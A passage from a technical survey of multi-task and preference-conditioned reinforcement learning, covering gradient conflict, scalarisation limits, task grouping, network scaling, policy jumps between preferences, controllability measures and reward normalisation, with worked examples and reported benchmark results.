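| Label half as strong (0.5 and −0.5) | (2, 1) and (−2, 1) | −3 | 0 and 0 | about 8 |
| Full label, task 1's rewards 9 times as large | (18, 18) and (−2, 2) | 0 | 0 and 0 | 20 |

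The step size is 0.25 in the first three cases. In the last case, that step would overshoot on task 1, so the table uses 1/36. This smaller step solves task 1 at once but improves task 2 slowly.

Only the lack of capacity causes a permanent loss. The smallest network uses the same action for both tasks, and one action cannot be both 1 and −1, so no training method would help. Adding a second parameter removes both the loss and the conflict. With the weak label, the gradients conflict and training is slower, but it still reaches the solution. Unequal rewards also slow training. When the network is too small, unequal rewards determine which task has the larger loss. If task 1's rewards are 9 times as large, the action settles at 0.8, and the losses in the original units are 0.04 for task 1 and 3.24 for task 2.

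An experiment on a real problem would vary the three factors separately by training a shared policy with and without rescaled rewards, in a small and a large network, and with and without a method that removes conflict. Each version would be compared with specialists trained with the same algorithm and network size. This would not fully separate capacity from conflict, because a larger network can also reduce conflict. A further test is to train the small shared network to copy the specialists' actions. If it then gets as much reward as they do, the small network had enough capacity and the original training was the problem.

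### Removing conflict or adding up the gradients

Yu and colleagues proposed the best-known method for removing conflict, PCGrad. When two gradients conflict, it subtracts from each the part that points against the other:

$$g_i\leftarrow g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j\qquad\text{if } g_i\cdot g_j<0$$

For the gradients (1, 0) and (−3, 4), this gives (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 4), which add up to (0.64, 4.48). The first task now gains 0.64α instead of losing 2α, and the second task's gain falls from 22α to 16α.

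Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World's sets of 10 and 50 robot-arm tasks. They used soft actor-critic, which trains an actor network (the policy) and a critic network that estimates future returns. They report that PCGrad solved all 10 tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the larger one, while an ordinary shared policy learned fewer than half of the tasks in either set. Separately trained policies eventually did as well as PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger. Taken at face value, these results suggest that conflict between tasks caused the shared policy's entire shortfall.

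Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, tested plain summation after storing more past experience, penalising large parameters in the actor and normalising each task's rewards. With these standard techniques, no special optimiser did significantly better than plain summation on either set of tasks. A run on 50 tasks took about 15 hours with plain summation and more than a week with PCGrad. Kurin and colleagues believe the baseline in Yu and colleagues' tests was weak because the rewards were not normalised.

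Kurin and colleagues also prove that PCGrad is equivalent to reweighting the tasks. In the example, its update (0.64, 4.48) equals 4 times the first gradient plus 1.12 times the second, so the task with smaller rewards gets a larger weight. PCGrad may therefore have helped by evening out rewards. Yu and colleagues found that a version that changed only the lengths of the gradients did much worse than the full method, but this does not rule out the reweighting explanation, because new weights also change the direction of the sum.

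Kurin and colleagues show that special optimisers are often unnecessary. They did not compare their shared policies with task-specific ones, so their work leaves open how far any shared policy was from the best return on each task.

Researchers still disagree about how much gradient conflict matters. In *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) name it as the main reason shared models can perform worse than single-task ones. *Recon* (2023) reports that gradient deconfliction methods reduce the number of conflicts only slightly, and in some cases increase it. It instead gives each task its own copy of the parameters where conflict is worst.

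Model size may explain part of the disagreement. According to *PiKE* (2025), conflicts are common in image tasks and small language models but rare in the training of large language models, where task gradients mostly align or are nearly at right angles. *PiKE* counts a conflict only when a task's gradient points against the sum of all the tasks' gradients. The gradients (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) point partly against each other but not against their sum, so *PiKE* would not count them as conflicting. Its counts therefore cannot be compared directly with counts based on pairs of tasks.

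### What a weighted sum cannot reach

Plain summation gives every task the same weight. Choosing the weights freely helps, but Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, prove that in small networks no choice of weights can reach some good compromises. They study a linear prediction network with q shared hidden units and a separate output for each of k tasks. If q is at least k, every task can reach its optimum at the same time, so the Pareto front is a single point and any positive weights lead to it. If q is smaller than k, the tasks compete for the hidden units.

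In a hypothetical example, a network with one hidden unit handles three tasks. Each task's score is the share of its best prediction that the network reproduces, and the best predictions for any two tasks have a correlation of −0.1.

| Network | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.352 | 0.352 | 0.352 | 1.056 |
| Lopsided | 0.733 | 0.183 | 0.183 | 1.100 |
| Random choice among three lopsided networks, one favouring each task | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 1.100 |

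No network does better than the balanced one on every task, so the balanced network lies on the Pareto front. Equal weights still lead to a lopsided network because its total score is higher, and unequal weights favour some task even more. Picking one of the three lopsided networks at random for each input gives every task a better average score than the balanced network does. Hu and colleagues propose this kind of randomisation as a general remedy.

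With one hidden unit, weighted sums reach the whole front only if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be reversed so that no two are negatively correlated. Here that is impossible, because reversing one task's predictions changes the sign of two correlations and always leaves at least one negative. If the best predictions are random, the probability of meeting the condition shrinks exponentially with the square of the number of tasks.

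Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in data from a robot arm. They trained 100,000 networks with one hidden unit on weighted sums of three task losses, choosing the task weights at random for each network. The results clustered around solutions that did well on only one or two tasks. They also tested two versions of an optimiser that searches for an update direction that improves every task, and these found balanced solutions that none of the weighted sums had reached.

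The proofs cover only linear networks with either one hidden unit or one fewer hidden unit than there are tasks. They are compatible with Kurin and colleagues' results if the networks Kurin and colleagues tested were large enough for the tasks not to compete.

### Dividing the tasks among several policies

Another response is to train together only the tasks that help each other. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation*, argue that one policy for all n objectives becomes suboptimal as n grows. They divide the objectives into k groups, with k much smaller than n, and train one policy per group. By their definition, tasks i and j show negative transfer if

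$$R_{\{i,j\}}<\frac{R_i+R_j}{2}$$

The left side is the average return on the two tasks after joint training, and the right side is the average after separate training. Because both sides are averages, a large gain on one task can hide harm to the other.

Testing every possible group would take up to $2^n$ training runs. Their algorithm, PolicyGradEx, estimates the results instead:

1. It trains a meta-policy with parameters θ* on all tasks together.
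2. It runs the meta-policy on each task. For every action, it records the gradient of the action's log-probability, $g_t$, and the advantage, $A_t$, which measures how much better the action was than average. A random projection compresses each gradient to 400 numbers.
3. It draws random subsets of the tasks and estimates how fine-tuning on each would change the parameters. For a small change Δ, a first-order approximation gives the new log-probability of each action:

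$$\log\pi_{\theta^*+\Delta}(a_t\mid s_t)\approx\log\pi_{\theta^*}(a_t\mid s_t)+g_t^{\top}\Delta$$

4. For each subset, it finds the Δ that makes good actions likelier and bad ones less likely. This is a logistic regression on the stored data, so it needs no further reinforcement learning:

$$\min_\Delta\ \sum_t |A_t|\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A_t)\,g_t^{\top}\Delta}\big)$$

5. It scores each pair of tasks by the average estimated performance of the subsets that contain both, then sorts the tasks into k groups with high scores.

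Finally, Zhang and colleagues train a separate policy for each group. On Meta-World's 10 tasks, they used three groups and compared the results with those of four single networks and two other ways of forming groups. Soft modularisation, PaCo and CARE are single-network designs that adjust how much the tasks share.

| Method | Number of policies | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-task training | 1 | 71.3% |
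| PaCo | 1 | 73.1% |
| Soft modularisation | 1 | 82.0% |
| CARE | 1 | 84.0% |
| Random groups | 3 | 58.2% |
| Groups with similar gradients | 3 | 69.6% |
| PolicyGradEx | 3 | 94.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 16% over the baselines across Meta-World and three simpler control problems. On Meta-World, the gain is 21% over the average of the four single networks and 12% over the best of them, CARE. Three policies have more parameters than one, but random groups had the same extra parameters and did worst, so capacity alone does not explain the result. Groups with similar gradients also did poorly, which is further evidence that gradient conflict does not reliably predict negative transfer.

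For the three control problems, Zhang and colleagues picked one task from each group, trained a single MAML meta-policy on those tasks, and adapted it to 50 unseen tasks. The results show that the groups help in choosing training tasks, but the experiments did not compare one policy with several.

The other two headline figures are also limited in scope. PolicyGradEx used up to 26 times less computation than full training to find the groups, but this excludes training the final policies. Its groups agreed reasonably well with those from full training, scoring 0.73 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 means identical groups and random grouping scores about 0.2. The approximation error of about 2% applies to the log-probabilities of actions when the parameters move by at most 1%. The error rose to as much as 10% when the parameters moved by about 5%.

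The main results include no task-specific policies, so they do not measure the optimality gap. The success rate was 89.5% with two groups, 94.0% with three and 95.1% with four, so most of the benefit came from the first few splits.

These tests provide little support for the claim that a single policy gets worse as n grows, because the main comparisons kept the number of tasks at 10. In a separate Meta-World test, the difference between training and test loss rose as the number of tasks went from one to three, then fell as more were added. Zhang and colleagues interpret the fall as positive transfer. They did not test whether a much larger single network would match the three policies.

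### How much of the gap larger networks remove

Two of the designs in that comparison, soft modularisation and PaCo, have more parameters than the simple networks often used as baselines. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) widened a simple network to match the parameter count of each of these designs and of a third. The simple network matched or beat all three on Meta-World. Widening it further improved its performance, with diminishing returns.

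They then varied the sizes of the actor and the critic separately. Shrinking the actor's layers from 1,024 units to 400 or 200 made little difference, but shrinking the critic's layers lowered success substantially. The capacity limit was therefore mostly in the critic, which estimates returns during training. A trained policy runs without its critic, so a small policy may be able to serve many tasks if it is trained with a large critic.

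McLean and colleagues did not train specialists. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, did, on benchmarks with 283 tasks in total, including humanoid robots, robot hands and Atari games. Their method, BRC, makes three changes to a standard algorithm:

- The critic is much larger, and extra connections and normalisation keep its training stable.
- The critic predicts a distribution over normalised returns instead of a single number, so tasks with large rewards do not dominate.
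- Each task has a learned list of numbers, an embedding, that the networks receive as an input.

Training a standard soft actor-critic policy on many tasks lowered its average performance. But with BRC, the shared model matched or outperformed specialists trained with the same method. Specialists stopped improving at around 64 million parameters, while the shared model was still improving beyond 250 million. To match the best specialists on a benchmark of 20 humanoid tasks, the shared model needed half as many samples per task and one-fortieth as many updates.

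Larger networks had fewer conflicts between gradients. Nauman and colleagues also trained models on three, six or nine humanoid tasks. Returns on the three tasks common to all the runs rose with the number of tasks, especially in the largest models. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Zhang and colleagues' claim about growing n, at least for related tasks and large networks.

Nauman and colleagues tested every combination of the three changes, which comes close to the experiment needed to separate the causes. The larger critic accounted for about 60% of the improvement over the original algorithm, and the other two changes, which deal with reward size and task descriptions, accounted for the rest. Removing any of the three lowered performance. The 60% is a share of the total improvement, not of the optimality gap. It also includes the effect of the more stable design, since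 enlarging an ordinary critic made performance worse on the same humanoid tasks. McLean and colleagues' plain networks did improve with size, perhaps because Meta-World's tasks are easier and more alike.

On these benchmarks, the shared model did at least as well as the specialists on average. But the comparison favours it, because each specialist had the same number of samples per task and could not learn from the other tasks' data. Longer training might therefore have helped the specialists more than the shared model. Averaging over many tasks also favours it, since a few tasks could still suffer negative transfer.

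A larger network alone is not always enough. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained PPO at four network sizes on each of two simulated robots, one task at a time. Larger networks brought little or no benefit. When the network also had to predict what would happen next, it did better at every size. Such predictions give the network more information to learn from at each step than rewards alone.

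The same kind of prediction helped on many tasks. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained one policy on 200 tasks, including walking, handling objects and arcade games, and its performance rose steadily with network size. In smaller tests, removing the part of the network that learned to predict left many of the critic's units inactive, so the network used less of its capacity. A shared policy can therefore run short of usable capacity even with plenty of parameters. They did not compare the 200-task policy with task-specific policies, so the size of its optimality gap is unknown.

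## Why nearby preferences can call for very different policies

The best policy may change abruptly between two similar preferences, as Hyper-MORL's policies did on HalfCheetah. Linear scalarisation makes these jumps common. Because of them, a network can lose return even when it has enough capacity and little interference between tasks.

### Three policies and a jump

Suppose a robot with two goals can follow three policies. Policy A returns (10, 0), policy B returns (0, 10) and policy C returns (4, 4). The table shows the weighted sums of each policy's returns.

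| Preference vector | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 9 | 1 | 4 | A |
| (0.51, 0.49) | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4 | A |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 5 | 4 | A or B |
| (0.49, 0.51) | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4 | B |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 9 | 4 | B |

Neither A nor B dominates C, but no weights select C, because A or B always has a weighted score of at least 5. Moving the first weight from 0.51 to 0.49 switches the selected policy from A to B, which changes the user's returns from (10, 0) to (0, 10). This jump in returns can occur whether or not the networks' parameters form the separate families that Xu and colleagues described.

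The best weighted sum barely changes near equal weights. At (0.51, 0.49), choosing B instead of A lowers the weighted sum by only 0.2. A mistake close to the jump loses little by this measure, but a user whose weights were a rough guess might care a lot about which policy they got.

Tossing a coin to choose between A and B before each episode gives average returns of (5, 5), which beats C on both goals. No choice of weights makes this mixture the only best policy either. At equal weights, every mixture of A and B scores 5, and at any other weights A or B alone does better.

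### What a smooth network does at the jump

A preference-conditioned network usually computes a smooth function of the preference weights, so it tends to spread the change from B to A over a range of preferences. How much this hurts performance depends on what the network outputs.

Suppose it outputs the probability of following A, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the first weight goes from 0.4 to 0.6. At (0.55, 0.45) it follows A 75% of the time and averages (7.5, 2.5). The weighted sum is 5.25, about 5% less than A's 5.5.

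Now suppose the network outputs a steering angle and there is an obstacle ahead. A passes it on the left with an angle of −1, and B passes it on the right with an angle of 1. If the angle changes steadily over the same range of weights, the network outputs 0 at equal weights and drives into the obstacle. If a crash returns (0, 0), the user gets nothing. A policy that adds bell-shaped noise around one angle has the same problem, because it cannot make both sides likely and the middle unlikely. If the angle changed more steeply with the weights, the network would crash for fewer preferences, but a continuous change from −1 to 1 must still pass through 0.

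### What randomised policies repair

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the average returns of randomised policies form a convex set when there are finitely many states and actions, so if two lists of returns are attainable, every point on the straight line between them is too. These policies need no memory because their action probabilities depend only on the current state. Researchers had long believed that this set was not convex, and that weighted sums missed the points where its boundary curved inward.

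In the example, every point on the line from A to B is attainable, so C is no longer on the Pareto front. Lu and colleagues also prove that every point on the front is optimal for some non-negative weights, so linear scalarisation does not, in principle, rule out any Pareto-optimal policy.

Preference weights still give no way to choose most points on the front. The front consists of corners joined by flat pieces, like the line from A to B, and almost every preference vector selects a corner. Only weights exactly perpendicular to a flat piece make its interior points optimal, and then all points on that piece are tied. Training may end at any of them, and the slightest change in the weights makes a corner the only optimum again. Many algorithms also favour deterministic policies. In a two-state problem that Lu and colleagues work through, the only deterministic policies on the front were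 its corners.

The convexity result also assumes that every randomised policy is available. A network limited to bell-shaped noise around one action cannot represent all of them, so the set of returns it can reach may still be non-convex.

Lu and colleagues' remedy, concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning (CAPQL), adds a bonus to every reward equal to α times the entropy of the action probabilities. Entropy is larger when the probabilities are more even. The bonus rounds off the front, so every preference has one best point, which moves continuously with the weights. For a single choice among A, B and C, each option's best probability is proportional to exp(its weighted sum/α).

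| α | Average returns at (0.5, 0.5) | Average returns at (0.51, 0.49) | Loss of weighted return at (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any mixture of A and B | (10, 0) | 0% |
| 0.1 | (5.0, 5.0) | (8.8, 1.2) | 0% |
| 1 | (4.8, 4.8) | (5.3, 4.4) | 0.4% |
| 5 | (4.7, 4.7) | (4.8, 4.6) | 24% |

A larger bonus makes the change more gradual but reduces returns more for users with a clear preference. It also gives C some probability, so the returns at equal weights fall below 5.

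On four simulated robots, CAPQL earned higher average returns than conditioned networks without the bonus, and its results varied less between training runs. Lu and colleagues attribute the other networks' instability to the jumps, since a tiny change in the preference weights can completely change the returns a network has to predict. On the Hopper, a larger α made training faster and steadier, but the final return fell at 0.8, the largest value they tried. They used only preference vectors within 22.5 degrees of equal weights, so they did not test the lopsided preferences for which the bonus does the most harm.

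### Envelope Q-learning

Yang and colleagues tackled a related problem, in which a network finds a good solution while training on one preference but fails to use it for another. The ordinary update of the return estimates Q(s, a, w) considers only those made for the preference w itself. Envelope Q-learning also searches over the estimates made for other preferences w′:

$$Q(s,a,w)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[Q(s',a^{*},w^{*})\big]$$

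$$(a^{*},w^{*})=\arg\max_{a',\,w'}\ w^{\top}Q(s',a',w')$$

Suppose the network has learned the returns of both A and B but matches them to the wrong preferences, predicting B's returns, (0, 10), for the preference (0.6, 0.4) and A's returns, (10, 0), for (0.4, 0.6). The ordinary update for (0.6, 0.4) uses B's returns, which are worth 4 under that preference. The envelope update compares both and uses A's, which are worth 6.

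The program compares a random sample of preferences because searching over all of them would take too long. Like PD-MORL, it also reuses each recorded step with newly drawn preferences. Other methods relabel the data with the trade-off the robot actually achieved, which can backfire. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a hopping robot that falls within a few dozen steps. Relabelling then replaces every preference requested in that episode with the same narrow trade-off.

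For their convergence proof, Yang and colleagues measure the distance between two estimates by the largest difference in their weighted sums:

$$d(Q,Q')=\sup_{s,a,w}\big|w^{\top}\big(Q(s,a,w)-Q'(s,a,w)\big)\big|$$

They state that each update multiplies this distance by at most γ, so repeated updates shrink the distance to the optimal estimate to zero. The network would then predict the right weighted sum for every preference, but not necessarily the right list of returns. For example, (10, 0) and (0, 10) both count as correct at equal weights because their weighted sums are the same. The theorem assumes exact updates, so it does not cover a neural network's errors.

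The shrinking step can fail under this definition. For example, two estimates could both be (0, 0) for every preference except equal weights, where one is (10, 0) and the other is (0, 10). Their distance is 0, because both weighted sums are 5 at equal weights. But for a user with weights (0.6, 0.4), the envelope update gets 6 from the first estimate and 4 from the second, so the distance after the update is above 0. The conclusion still holds, because for each preference the best weighted sum over all the stored lists follows the ordinary single-goal update, which converges.

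The jumps also affect training. Yang and colleagues note that having many separate best solutions makes the training loss far from smooth. Their program therefore starts with a loss that compares whole lists of returns and gradually replaces it with one that compares only weighted sums. In the example, the correct list jumps at equal weights, but the correct weighted sum, max(10w₁, 10w₂), only has a kink there.

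Yang and colleagues write that some earlier methods "only learn an 'average' policy over the space of preferences". They mean methods that combine the goals into one before training and then use ordinary reinforcement learning, so every user gets the same policy. The criticism does not apply to conditioned networks, one of which they trained with the ordinary update as a baseline.

They compared the two updates on a problem with a known optimum, a tree with 64 fruits that differ in six nutrients, where each fruit is the best choice for some preference. On average, the envelope update came within 0.6% of the optimal return and the ordinary update within 1.6%. Both methods did worse on a tree with 128 fruits than on one with 32, as expected if difficulty grows with the number of separate best policies. On Super Mario Bros., where the optimum is unknown, the envelope update averaged 321 and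 the ordinary one 163, though results varied widely between runs.

### A target that moves continuously

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, replace the weighted sum with smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation:

$$u(J,w)=-\tau\log\sum_{k=1}^{m}\exp\!\left(\frac{w_k\,(I_k-J_k)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $J_k$ is the return on goal k, and $I_k$ is a value at least as high as any attainable return on that goal. The weights therefore multiply shortfalls instead of returns. The parameter τ controls the smoothing. As τ approaches 0, u approaches minus the largest weighted shortfall, so the best policy is the one whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest.

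In the example, take I = (10, 10) and allow any mixture of A and B. Setting the derivative of u to zero gives

$$J_1=10\,w_1+\tau\ln\frac{w_1}{w_2},\qquad J_2=10-J_1$$

with both returns kept between 0 and 10. With little smoothing, the preference (0.3, 0.7) gives about (3, 7), where both weighted shortfalls are 2.1. With τ = 1 it gives (2.2, 7.8), and with τ above about 3.5 it gives B, the same choice as the weighted sum. At low τ, moving the first weight from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the returns only from (4.9, 5.1) to (5.1, 4.9). If the robot cannot randomise, the rule with little smoothing selects C whenever the first weight is between 0.375 and 0.625.

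The same weights express a different preference under the new rule. For a user with weights (0.3, 0.7), the weighted sum is 5.8 for (3, 7) and 7 for B, so a policy that is optimal under the new rule has an optimality gap of 17% under the old one. Designers have to decide which rule better represents what users mean by their weights.

The new rule also scores average returns, so choosing between A and B by coin toss counts as balanced, even though the agent completely neglects one goal in every episode. Kubo and colleagues distinguish this from scoring each episode and then averaging the scores. A user who needs some of both goals in every episode would be better off with C.

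For problems with finitely many situations and actions, Kubo and colleagues prove three results about randomised policies:

- Each preference with positive weights has exactly one best list of returns, and it lies on the Pareto front.
- Every point on the front is best for some positive weights.
- If every weight stays above a fixed positive minimum, the best returns change by at most a constant times the change in the weights.

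The best returns are unique because maximising u is the same as minimising a sum of exponentials, which is strictly convex. If two different lists of returns tied for best, their midpoint would be better than either. Several policies may still achieve these best returns.

The constant in the last result can be huge. In the example, with τ = 1 and weights of at least 0.1, the formula in the proof allows the returns to change by more than 20 million per unit of weight, although the actual rate never exceeds about 17. The theorem rules out jumps, but it does not guarantee that the change will be easy for a network to learn.

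Their algorithm, Concave Mirror Descent Policy Iteration (CMDPI), repeats four steps for each preference:

1. It calculates the current policy's return on each goal.
2. It gives each goal a temporary reward weight equal to the derivative of u with respect to that goal's return.
3. It uses these weights to combine the rewards, then estimates the value of each action, with a penalty for moving away from the current policy.
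4. It raises the probability of actions with high values and lowers the rest.

Suppose the user's preference is (0.3, 0.7), τ is 1 and the policy starts at (5, 5). The weighted shortfalls are 1.5 and 3.5, so the second goal gets about 95% of the temporary weight and the policy shifts towards B. At (2.2, 7.8) the two temporary weights are equal, so A and B are equally good and the policy stops changing. In general, the remaining shortfall in u after k rounds is at most a constant divided by k. The policy after any finite number of rounds varies continuously with the preference.

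These guarantees cover only the tabular case, in which the program stores separate action probabilities for every situation. The neural-network version applies the formula to the estimated future returns in each situation rather than to the whole policy's return. It also has to estimate I from the rewards seen so far.

Kubo and colleagues tested the network version on eight discrete-action tasks, using 2 million steps and eight runs per method. The table compares it with a conditioned network trained on weighted sums and with C-MORL, which trains a set of separate policies. Expected utility is the best score that any policy in the set achieves for each preference, averaged over preferences.

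| Task | Hypervolume: weighted sum | CMDPI | C-MORL | Expected utility: weighted sum | CMDPI | C-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep sea treasure (×10³) | 0.80 | 1.01 | 1.99 | 2.60 | 3.18 | 6.68 |
| Deep sea treasure, concave (×10³) | 2.01 | 8.31 | 6.74 | 3.3 | 41.5 | 33.6 |
| Fishwood (×10³) | 0.56 | 1.56 | 0.05 | 91.6 | 76.5 | 45.9 |
| Fruit tree (×10⁴) | 0.53 | 1.52 | 0.09 | 4.27 | 4.85 | 4.41 |
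| Lunar lander (×10¹⁰) | 0.00 | 0.78 | 2.91 | 12.1 | −8.6 | −4.4 |
| Minecart (×10) | 0.00 | 6.51 | 0.00 | −6.45 | −4.11 | −0.99 |
| Reacher (×10⁶) | 1.36 | 1.47 | 1.29 | 22.8 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| Four rooms (×10) | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 1.96 | 1.90 | 0.00 |

The multipliers apply only to hypervolume. CMDPI had a larger hypervolume than the weighted-sum network on all eight tasks but a higher expected utility on only five. Among six methods, its average rank on hypervolume was 1.75, ahead of the next best at 3.00. Its average rank on expected utility was 3.12 against 3.38, a difference well within the margin of error.

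The A, B and C example suggests why the two measures disagree. For users who judge by weighted sums, A and B are enough, so adding the points between them does not increase expected utility. Adding them does raise the hypervolume from 0 to 50, measured from the origin.

CMDPI's single network also had a larger hypervolume than C-MORL's separate policies on six of the eight tasks. Those policies shared the same 2 million steps, so the comparison does not measure the optimality gap against fully trained specialists.

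Kubo and colleagues applied a simpler method with the same scalarisation to robots with continuous actions. On the two-goal HalfCheetah, the version with a learned simulator spaced its solutions far more evenly than its weighted-sum counterpart. The average squared distance between neighbouring solutions was 0.35 million, compared with 4.91 million. But the learned-simulator version's hypervolume was 11% smaller, so its returns were lower on at least part of the front.

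### Whether behaviour follows the request

Controllability is the degree to which changing the preference input changes behaviour in the intended way. Hypervolume can fail to measure it at all, as in a hypothetical case with three networks and users whose preference weights are spread evenly. The first network gives each user the better of policies A and B, the second gives each user the worse one, and the third always follows policy C.

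| Network | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Expected utility | Average weighted return users actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of A and B | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Worse of A and B | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Always C | 16 | 4 | 4 |

Hypervolume ranks the unresponsive network first. Neither standard measure can distinguish the correct network from the reversed one, because both depend only on the set of returns, not on which user received each one.

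de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, found this problem in trained policies. They compared a conditioned policy with two policies that had no preference input, on three video games. For each type of policy, they trained 30 and tested the best one at 30 evenly spaced preference vectors.

| Game | Hypervolume: conditioned | Hypervolume: best policy without preference input | Rank correlation for each goal |
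|---|---|---|---|
| Battle arena | 0.37 | 1.33 | 0.52, 0.74, 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.02 | 1.17 | −0.16, −0.66, 0.96 |
| Tetris | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |

On two of the three games, a policy that ignored the user had the larger hypervolume. It also had the higher expected utility on those games, although the difference on Snake was tiny.

The last column shows Spearman's rank correlation between the weight on a goal and the return on that goal, a measure proposed by de las Heras Molins and colleagues. It is 1 if a higher weight always comes with a higher return and −1 if it always comes with a lower one. In Snake, users who put more weight on the reward linked to corpses tended to get less of it. The researchers suspect a problem with the reward design. An optimal policy never earns less on a goal when that goal's weight rises and the other weights keep their proportions, so a strongly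 negative correlation is also evidence that the policy was suboptimal for some preferences.

Rank correlation also has limits. A network that always chooses correctly between A and B scores about 0.87, because its returns take only two values. A network whose returns move steadily from (4.9, 5.1) to (5.1, 4.9) scores a perfect 1, although users would hardly notice the change.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, therefore measure the size of the response as well. They trained humanoid robots in simulation to walk with adjustable energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. The walking task itself kept a fixed weight. They then raised one style weight from 0.05 to 0.95 while the others kept their proportions, and recorded two slopes:

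- *Response* is the average change in the chosen goal's return per unit of weight.
- *Leakage* is the average size of the corresponding change in the other goals.

Selectivity is response divided by leakage. Even an optimal policy can have leakage, because raising one weight lowers the others. For example, moving from B to A gains 10 on one goal and loses 10 on the other, so an optimal policy would have a selectivity of 1. The slopes also cannot detect jumps, because with evenly spaced weights the intermediate changes cancel out, leaving only the difference between the two ends.

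Huang and colleagues used these measures to compare points at which training can combine the goals. Early combination adds the weighted rewards before the critic estimates future returns. Later combination estimates how good each action is for each goal separately, then takes a weighted sum of those estimates.

| Simulation framework | Combination | Hypervolume | Response | Leakage | Selectivity | Task return |
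|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions | early | 0.316 | 0.454 | 0.285 | 1.61 | 0.761 |
| ProtoMotions | later | 0.109 | 0.232 | 0.108 | 2.16 | 0.409 |
| MimicKit | early | 0.238 | 0.510 | 0.402 | 1.27 | 0.870 |
| MimicKit | later | 0.298 | 0.485 | 0.350 | 1.39 | 0.865 |

In ProtoMotions, early combination scored better on hypervolume, while later combination scored better on selectivity. The more selective policy was hardly better for users, since it responded half as strongly and earned about half the task return. In MimicKit, later combination did better on both measures while barely reducing task performance. Later combination reduced leakage in both frameworks, but Huang and colleagues did not establish why the hypervolume rankings differed. In ProtoMotions they also tried PCGrad, which removes gradient conflict, and it did about as well as the other forms of later combination.

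### Normalised rewards can change the preference

A network can also respond to a different preference from the one the user entered. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) notes that searching for policies by preference is often sensitive to the scales of the goals. Engineers commonly normalise rewards to deal with this, but *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) shows that the order of the steps matters.

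Their training method runs a group of attempts with the same preference and compares each attempt's return with the group average. It then divides by the group's standard deviation. If the program combines the goals first and divides afterwards, every goal shrinks by the same factor and the preference is unchanged. If it divides each goal's return by its own standard deviation, $s_i$, before combining them, it optimises for different weights:

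$$\tilde w_i=\frac{w_i/s_i}{\sum_j w_j/s_j}$$

Suppose a user enters (0.6, 0.4), and returns on the first goal vary twice as much within the group as returns on the second. The effective preference becomes about (0.43, 0.57), which switches the best policy under a weighted sum from A to B. Under the weights the user entered, B's return of (0, 10) is worth 4, while A's return of (10, 0) is worth 6. Near a jump, a moderate distortion of the weights is enough to reverse the behaviour.

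Rownak and colleagues prove that the ratio between the largest and smallest standard deviations limits how far any weight can move. If all the standard deviations differ, only users who care about a single goal keep their exact preference. This distortion also changes during training, because the standard deviations depend on the current policy.

Earlier work recommends normalising each goal separately because a goal whose returns vary widely can dominate the update if the program combines the goals first. Rownak and colleagues accept that each order preserves one thing and distorts another. They normalise after weighting, but fixed constants already put their costs on a common scale.

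One test of the method used a simulated hybrid truck with six objectives, including reducing fuel use, battery ageing and emissions. The truck had to finish each trip with its battery within 0.2 percentage points of 55% charge. Averaged over ten training runs, the conditioned policy met this limit for between 23 and 32 of 32 preferences, depending on the route. Seven specialists, each trained for as long as the conditioned policy, met it in three to six cases per route. The specialists lacked one of the method's safeguards for the battery limit, so conditioning alone may not explain the difference.

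When Rownak and colleagues normalised each cost before weighting it, the final charge exceeded the permitted range by up to 0.3 percentage points, and the results varied little with the preference. This fits their analysis, but they trained that version only once.

The same arithmetic applies to Kubo and colleagues' tests, which normalised each goal's rewards separately during training but reported scores using the original rewards. Their networks may therefore have learned a somewhat different trade-off from the one each preference vector described, and hypervolume would not reveal the difference.

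## Performance on tasks and preferences missing from training

A universal policy can do well on every task it trained on and still do badly on a new one. The generalisation gap measures the size of this drop but not its cause. The policy may have memorised the training tasks, it may interpolate poorly between them, or the new task may lie outside the range that training covered.

### Telling the causes apart

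Suppose a robot trains to run at target speeds of 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, and an engineer then enters other targets. The table shows the speeds that three hypothetical networks reach. All three match the training targets exactly.

| Target speed | Memorises | Interpolates badly | Fails only outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 2.6 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

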